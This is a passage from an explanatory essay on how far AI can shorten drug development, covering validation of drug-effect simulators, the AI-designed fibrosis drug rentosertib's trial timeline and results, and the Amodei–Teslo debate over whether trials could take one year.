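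The FDA (2024) accepted the Liver-Chip into the first of three qualification steps for a narrow use, comparing a new drug's risk of liver damage with that of another drug in the same class. Companies would use the results when they apply to begin human trials. Emulate has now submitted the material for the last step, and the FDA has yet to decide. The FDA says it has also accepted an AI model of the liver into the same program.

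None of this replaces trials of whether a drug works in people, which US law has required since 1962. It also saves less time than it might seem. For a pill that people take for years, companies usually test whether it causes cancer in a two-year rat study, but they mostly run that study during the human trials. Replacing the rats would spare animals and save money but have little effect on the date of approval.

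The FDA makes one exception to its requirement for human efficacy trials. Since 2002 it has been able to approve drugs against threats such as anthrax and radiation based on animal experiments, because deliberately exposing people would be unethical. Scientists must understand reasonably well how the threat harms the body and how the drug prevents it, and the drug must normally work in more than one species. An aging drug wouldn't qualify, since researchers can ethically test it in people.

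### Checking a 30-year prediction

If a simulator predicts that a drug taken from age 50 will add ten years of life, nobody can check the prediction, because nobody has taken the drug for 30 years. This extends Kelly's argument about simulated cells to whole lives, and it is the strongest objection to Kurzweil's forecast.

Some 30-year predictions can be checked without waiting 30 years. The Framingham Heart Study has followed residents of a Massachusetts town since 1948. Researchers could give a simulator only the data collected up to 1990, use it to predict who would be alive in 2020, and check the predictions against the study's records the same day. That would test its predictions for people living ordinary lives with ordinary medicine.

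Researchers can test a simulator's predictions about treatment against old trials. In a Scottish trial that ended in 1995, 6,595 men took the statin pravastatin or a placebo for about five years. Researchers kept tracking them through health records, and over 20 years the death rate was about 13% lower among the men assigned to the statin. A good simulator should be able to predict that difference from the first five years of data. Its developers would have to make sure that it hadn't been trained on published papers that report the result.

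Even if a simulator correctly predicted the results of all 20 old trials it was tested on, its true error rate could be as high as 14%. As with aging clocks, success on familiar drugs would also be weak evidence that it could predict the effects of a therapy that reprograms cells.

Prediction from known mechanisms is enough for some decisions. A company can use it to reject a drug, because a false alarm loses one candidate, while human trials may still catch a danger the model missed. It can also be enough for a small change to a product already tested in people. Each year the FDA approves flu vaccines against new strains without new trials to show that they prevent illness, because manufacturers make them the same way as earlier vaccines and the body responds in a familiar way. If a first rejuvenation therapy passed a long trial, regulators might treat a slightly improved version similarly,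 and de Grey's later therapies could arrive sooner.

For the first therapy, understanding the mechanism would be enough only if researchers knew nearly everything that kills old people and how the treatment affects each of those causes. Without that knowledge, they could compare a simulator's predictions with the results of a running trial each year, and trust the later predictions more as the earlier ones proved correct. Some people could then start treatment sooner, but they would face a risk that the first years of the trial can't reveal. A simulator that predicted no blood cancers from Skysona would have matched the trial results for about eight years.

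## Rentosertib and the dispute over one-year trials

No simulation can yet replace a human trial, but AI already designs drugs that enter trials. According to Insilico Medicine (2026), its drug rentosertib, for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), is the first drug designed with generative AI to reach phase 3. AI also chose the drug's target, the protein it blocks. Rentosertib's history shows which parts of development AI has shortened so far. It also bears on a 2026 dispute in which Dario Amodei suggested that better AI could cut clinical trials to about a year and Ruxandra Teslo replied that better drugs alone would not do it.

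### From a target to phase 3

Patients with IPF typically live two to four years after diagnosis. Approved drugs such as nintedanib and pirfenidone slow the scarring of the lungs but don't stop it.

*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how Insilico's software was used to find a new drug target. The software ranked genes using measurements from patients' tissue, known interactions between genes, and the text of papers, grants and trial records. To check it, the researchers trained the software on data from before a certain date and tested whether it picked the targets that drug companies pursued afterwards. The top-ranked target for fibrosis was TNIK, an enzyme involved in several of the processes that cause scarring. Nobody had studied it as a target for treating IPF.

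A second program ran 30 generative models in parallel to propose molecules that would block TNIK, and chemists made and tested the most promising. The first molecules blocked the enzyme well, but they dissolved poorly and liver enzymes broke them down too fast, so the team had to improve them. The software also relied on earlier laboratory work by other researchers, who had determined the shape of the part of TNIK that the drug fits into.

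The table combines dates from Insilico Medicine's *From Start to Phase 1 in 30 Months* (2022), the company's later *Preliminary Phase 2a Readout for a Novel Drug*, and Clinical Trials Arena. The last row is a forecast by Zuojun Xu, the trial's lead investigator, who expects approval three to four years after the start of phase 3 "under favorable conditions".

| Date | Step | Months since the start |
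| --- | --- | --- |
| About August 2019 | Search for a target begins | 0 |
| December 2020 | Insilico chooses the molecule, which it announces in February 2021 | 16 to 18 |
| November 2021 | First human dose, in Australia | 27 |
| February 2022 | Phase 1 begins | 30 |
| January 2023 | Phase 1 results | 41 |
| April 2023 | Phase 2a opens in China | 44 |
| August 2024 | Last patient visit in phase 2a | 60 |
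| September 2026 | First patient treated in phase 3 | 85 |
| 2029 or 2030 | Possible approval in China | 121 to 133 |

(Insilico announced the start of phase 3 on 7 July 2026, in *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026), and some news reports use that date, but the first patient received the drug two months later.)

Insilico took about a year and a half to get from the search for a target to a molecule. The company puts the usual time at two and a half to four years, *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* gives three to five, and Fortune (2021) reported that it often takes more than four. AI therefore seems to have saved between one and three and a half years. The comparison is rough because nobody ran the same project without AI, but Insilico reports similar speed across its 22 candidates from 2021 to 2024. It says they took 12 to 18 months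 each on average, and that chemists had to make only 60 to 200 molecules per project.

Rentosertib's development after the first human dose looks much closer to the industry norm. If Xu's forecast is right, it will take about eight or nine years. IQVIA, which runs trials for drug companies and sells health data, reports an industry median of 10 years for clinical development in 2025 in *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026). Rentosertib may be a year or two faster, but the comparison favors it because its end date is an optimistic forecast for one country.

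If an AI had found the molecule in a single day in 2019, it would have shortened the ten or eleven years to approval by a year and a half.

Very little of the wait so far has been for the drug to act. Volunteers took it for at most a week in phase 1 and patients took it for 12 weeks in phase 2a, a total of three months out of the 58 between the first human dose and the first phase 3 patient. Phase 1 needed somewhat longer than a week because doctors checked each dose for harm before giving a higher one, but it still took 11 months to produce results.

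The longest wait was the 25 months between the last visit in phase 2a and the first patient in phase 3, longer than the search for the drug. Insilico spent some of that time analysing and publishing its results and discussing the next trial with regulators. It had originally planned another phase 2 trial.

### The phase 2a result

The phase 2a trial mainly tested safety. The investigators also measured forced vital capacity, the volume of air a person can breathe out after a full breath, which falls as the lungs scar. They randomly assigned 71 patients to a placebo or one of three regimens. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports most of the results.

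| | Placebo | 30 mg once a day | 30 mg twice a day | 60 mg once a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patients | 17 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Patients with any adverse event | 70.6% | 72.2% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| Patients with a serious adverse event | 3 | 2 | 4 | 7 |

After 12 weeks, patients taking 60 mg once a day could breathe out 98.4 mL more on average, with a plausible range of 10.9 to 185.9 mL. Patients on placebo lost 20.3 mL on average, with a plausible range from a loss of 116.1 mL to a gain of 75.6 mL. Insilico reports that the improvement increased with the dose. *TechBio 3.0* points out that the gain at the highest dose exceeds the smallest change that makes a real difference to patients, about 80 mL.

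The comparison with placebo is less certain than the 98.4 mL figure makes it look. The difference between the two groups is about 119 mL, but the published ranges imply that the true difference could be anywhere from roughly −10 to 250 mL, which just includes no effect. The 60 mg group also did best of the three, so its result is probably partly luck.

Lung capacity is also hard to measure. According to Insilico Medicine, two patients had readings before treatment that differed by more than 600 mL between visits. One of them was in the placebo group, where an error of 600 mL in one patient would shift the group's average by 35 mL.

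Safety at the highest dose is a bigger concern. Seven of 18 patients (39%) had a serious adverse event, compared with three of 17 (18%) on placebo. Groups this small could differ that much by chance, and people with IPF are often very ill. But Insilico called serious events "rare" in its announcement when 16 of the 71 patients had one. *TechBio 3.0* states that the highest-dose group had no serious events related to treatment, which can be true only if the investigators attributed the events in all seven patients to other causes. Liver toxicity and diarrhea were the most common reasons for stopping the drug.

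The trial gave good reason to run a larger one, and Xu said the groups were too small to settle the matter. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* reports that a second phase 2a trial, in the United States, has a planned enrollment of 60 patients. That trial was still recruiting after the Chinese trial had finished.

### How long phase 3 will take

Phase 3 is due to enrol 320 patients at 47 centers in China and treat each of them for 52 weeks. Its main endpoint is the yearly rate at which lung capacity declines. The investigators will also record the time until each patient's disease first gets worse. International Business Times Australia's *Can AI Help Reverse Aging?* notes that the trial tests a treatment for IPF, not for aging.

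In phase 2a, each center recruited about one patient every four months. At that rate, 47 centers would need 27 months to find 320 patients, and the last patient would finish treatment around the end of 2029. Syfrah lists another IPF trial with a 52-week endpoint and a similar schedule of 3.2 years. Approval by September 2029, the early end of Xu's forecast, would therefore require much faster recruitment.

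With ten times as many centers, phase 3 of rentosertib could in principle take about 15 months instead of 39, because recruitment would take less than three months. If the drug had twice the effect that the investigators planned for, 80 patients would give the same chance of detecting it, and the trial would take about 19 months without adding centers. Regulators would probably want more than 80 patients to check for harm, and neither more centers nor a larger effect would shorten the 52 weeks of treatment.

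### Amodei's argument

Amodei argued in *Machines of Loving Grace* that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. A cancer drug that adds a few months of life needs a huge trial to prove it, and regulators then have to weigh a small benefit against serious side effects. A drug that works very well needs fewer patients and gets through review more easily, as the COVID-19 vaccines did. He thought a drug could go through the whole process in about a year.

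He qualified this by saying that some experiments have to be done in sequence, because each reveals something nobody could have worked out beforehand. He expected a few rounds to be enough, with many projects running in parallel. He also singled out aging as a field that needs a faster way to learn from experiments, since aging takes decades.

Teslo quotes an exchange from the 2026 interview in which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that most trials fail because the drug doesn't work. Amodei answered that as AI gets better at designing drugs, trials will be "much faster" and might take one year.

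Trial statistics support the first part of his argument. A trial needs about a tenth as many deaths to show that a drug halves the death rate as to show that it cuts the rate by a fifth. But the vaccines are a poor guide to drugs for chronic diseases, because they began to protect people within weeks. Patients need to take rentosertib for a year before anyone can measure its effect on their yearly decline. Even with instant recruitment and no gaps between phases, its trials would have taken at least 15 months.

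### Teslo's reply

Teslo, who co-founded a project to make clinical trials cheaper and more numerous, answers that Amodei has confused drugs' success rate with the time trials take. About 10% of drugs that enter trials now turn out to be safe and effective. Better design may raise that rate, but investigators must still recruit patients, ship the drug, satisfy regulators and wait for the drug to take effect.

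Teslo is right that confidence in a drug doesn't make its trial any shorter. Even if an AI were certain that a drug cut deaths by a fifth, a trial would need just as many deaths to prove it. But her two variables leave out the size of the drug's effect, which Amodei's essay relies on. AI could raise the success rate by finding more drugs with modest effects, in which case her objection holds fully. If it finds drugs with much larger effects, trials would become smaller and often shorter. She mentions in a footnote that trials can stop early when a drug works overwhelmingly well, but doesn't regard this as a general solution.

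Her second argument is that most AI models for drug development learn mainly from cell cultures and animals, which are an imperfect guide to people. To predict with near certainty that a drug will work, AI would need far more data from human trials, especially the small early ones that show how a drug behaves in the body, and those data arrive only as fast as people can run the trials.

In rentosertib's phase 2a trial, investigators took blood samples to see which proteins changed as patients' lungs improved, and Insilico plans to use the results to choose doses in later trials. Collecting that information from 71 people took 16 months. An inhaled version of the same molecule must now start again at phase 1, with about 80 people, according to Insilico Medicine's *Insilico's Rentosertib Inhalation Solution Receives IND Clearance* (2026). This is reasonable, since inhaling the drug exposes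 the lungs to much more of it, but it shows that even several years of human data can replace little of the testing a new version needs.

Teslo proposes speeding up early trials by changing the rules. In Australia, most can begin once an ethics committee approves them and the company notifies the regulator. Industry leaders told her informally that trial sites there can start about twice as fast as in the United States, where the FDA also reviews the plan. Rentosertib's first human trial took place in Australia, with eight volunteers, nine to eleven months after Insilico chose the molecule.

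She calls aging the most extreme case, because showing an effect on mortality or lasting health would mean following large numbers of people for decades. This is too pessimistic for mortality. A trial of 10,000 people around age 70 could take less than five years to detect a one-fifth reduction in deaths, provided the drug worked from the start. Showing that a drug started at 45 keeps people healthy into their eighties would take decades, as she says.

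### Osteoporosis as a test case

Teslo's main evidence is osteoporosis, for which researchers already have a reliable way to pick good drugs before human trials, as AI is expected to provide for other diseases. Female rats lose bone after their ovaries are removed, much as women do after menopause, and drugs that help the rats usually help women. About 84% of phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 58% across all diseases. Yet only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development, which Teslo attributes to the cost of trials that count fractures.

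The arithmetic supports her. In this field, a cheaper endpoint would save far more than a better way of choosing drugs. If a phase 3 trial costs $750 million, the middle of the range she gives, then an 84% success rate means spending about $900 million on these trials for each one that succeeds. A perfect success rate would cut that to $750 million, a saving of 16%. Measuring bone density instead of counting fractures could bring the cost of a trial below $100 million.

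Trial costs may not be the whole explanation. Doctors can already prescribe several effective osteoporosis drugs as cheap generics, so a new one would have to be considerably better to sell well, even if its trial cost little. The FDA's acceptance of bone density in December 2025 should help separate the two explanations. If Teslo is right, more companies should start developing osteoporosis drugs over the next few years.

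The 2015 study of cancer research that she cites also fits her view. It estimated that bringing a new treatment to market one year sooner would increase research spending on it by 7% to 23%. A faster trial would therefore attract money for other trials, which matters for aging because investors have stayed away from long prevention trials.

### What AI has changed so far

IQVIA's figures show little sign that drug development is speeding up. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that the median time from phase 1 to approval fell from 9.7 years in 2023 to 8.9 in 2024, then rose to 10 in 2025. IQVIA's *Therapeutic areas driving clinical trial growth* (2026) puts the median recruitment time in 2025 at more than 16 months. Much of that increase came from a larger share of cancer trials. The gaps between one trial and the next also grew by three months, according to the IQVIA Institute, the company's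 research arm.

These figures can't yet settle the dispute, because a drug approved in 2025 after ten years of testing entered phase 1 in 2015, before generative AI could have designed it. But the figures do support Teslo's account of where the time goes, since recruitment and gaps between trials depend more on organisation than on the quality of the drug.

The evidence on success rates is more encouraging. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) compares programs at small drug companies that used AI with those at similar companies that didn't. Over the latest three years, 75% of the AI programs succeeded in phase 1, a substantially higher rate than the others. The two groups did about equally well in phase 2, and too few AI programs have gone through phase 3 to compare. Success rates across the industry did not change.

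Roland takes the phase 2 result as good news because it suggests that AI isn't merely helping weak drugs pass phase 1 only to fail later. That is fair, but phase 2 is where researchers first learn whether acting on a target helps patients, and most of the AI programs designed molecules for targets that scientists already knew. AI may so far have produced molecules that are safer and behave better in the body without making researchers much better at choosing targets. The sample is also small, and companies that use AI may differ from the others in other ways, such as funding.

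AI can also help organise trials. *AI Could Reshape Clinical Trials* (Perrigo, 2026) reports a claim by Formation Bio, a company that buys promising drugs and tests them, that AI can save as much as half of a trial's time. The company uses AI to recruit patients, prepare regulatory filings and match drugs to diseases, but does not change the treatment period. Nobody independent has confirmed the figure, but it is plausible for a trial like rentosertib's. Halving that trial's 39 months would mean cutting recruitment from 27 months to about seven while keeping the full year of treatment. Teslo agrees that AI can help with such tasks, but expects the gains to stay small without changes to regulation.

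### Testing several drugs at once

A higher success rate can bring the first approved drug sooner even if every trial takes as long as before, because fewer attempts fail. How much sooner depends on how many drugs companies test at once. Suppose that N candidates start together, that each has a chance p of succeeding, and that a full round of testing takes T years. If they all fail, a new group starts. The expected time to the first success is

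E = T / (1 − (1 − p)ᴺ)

The denominator is the chance that at least one candidate in a round succeeds. With rounds of 10 years, IQVIA's median, the expected waits are:

| Candidates tested at once | 10% success rate | 20% success rate | 50% success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 years | 50 years | 20 years |
| 5 | 24 years | 15 years | 10.3 years |
| 20 | 11.4 years | 10.1 years | 10 years |

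The success rate matters a great deal to a company that tests one candidate at a time. With 20 candidates at once, raising the rate from 10% to 50% shortens the wait by less than a year and a half, because at least one of the 20 would probably have succeeded at the lower rate. No success rate can bring the wait below 10 years, but halving the length of each round would halve every waiting time in the table.

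The gain in phase 1 that Roland reports would be worth something in between. If AI raised phase 1 success from 50% to 75% and changed nothing else, the overall success rate would rise from 10% to 15%. With five candidates, the expected wait would fall from 24 years to 18. (The 50% is an assumption for illustration.)

The table overstates the time lost to failure, since most drugs that fail do so well before the end of phase 3. If a failed round took five years instead of 10, the average wait for a success with five candidates per round, each with a 10% chance, would be about 17 years rather than 24.

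It also assumes that the candidates succeed or fail independently, which is doubtful for aging. If 20 drugs all depend on the same mistaken theory, they will all fail, and testing them together is no better than testing one. For example, several companies developed drugs to raise HDL cholesterol, and none showed that raising it prevents heart attacks. A better understanding of aging would be more valuable than one would estimate from the table, because it would help researchers avoid a whole group of failures.

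Success rates matter most when researchers need the results of one trial to decide what to try next, as Amodei expects for some trials. Suppose that an aging drug takes two years to start reducing deaths and that researchers need three successive trials to find one that works. The three trials would take about 25 years with 10,000 people in each. With 100,000 in each, they would take seven to ten years, depending on how well the investigators could predict the two-year delay. These figures exclude recruitment, earlier phases and review. An AI that chose the right drug the first time would eliminate two of the trials and save roughly five to 17 years, compared with the one to three and a half years that AI seems to have saved in designing rentosertib.
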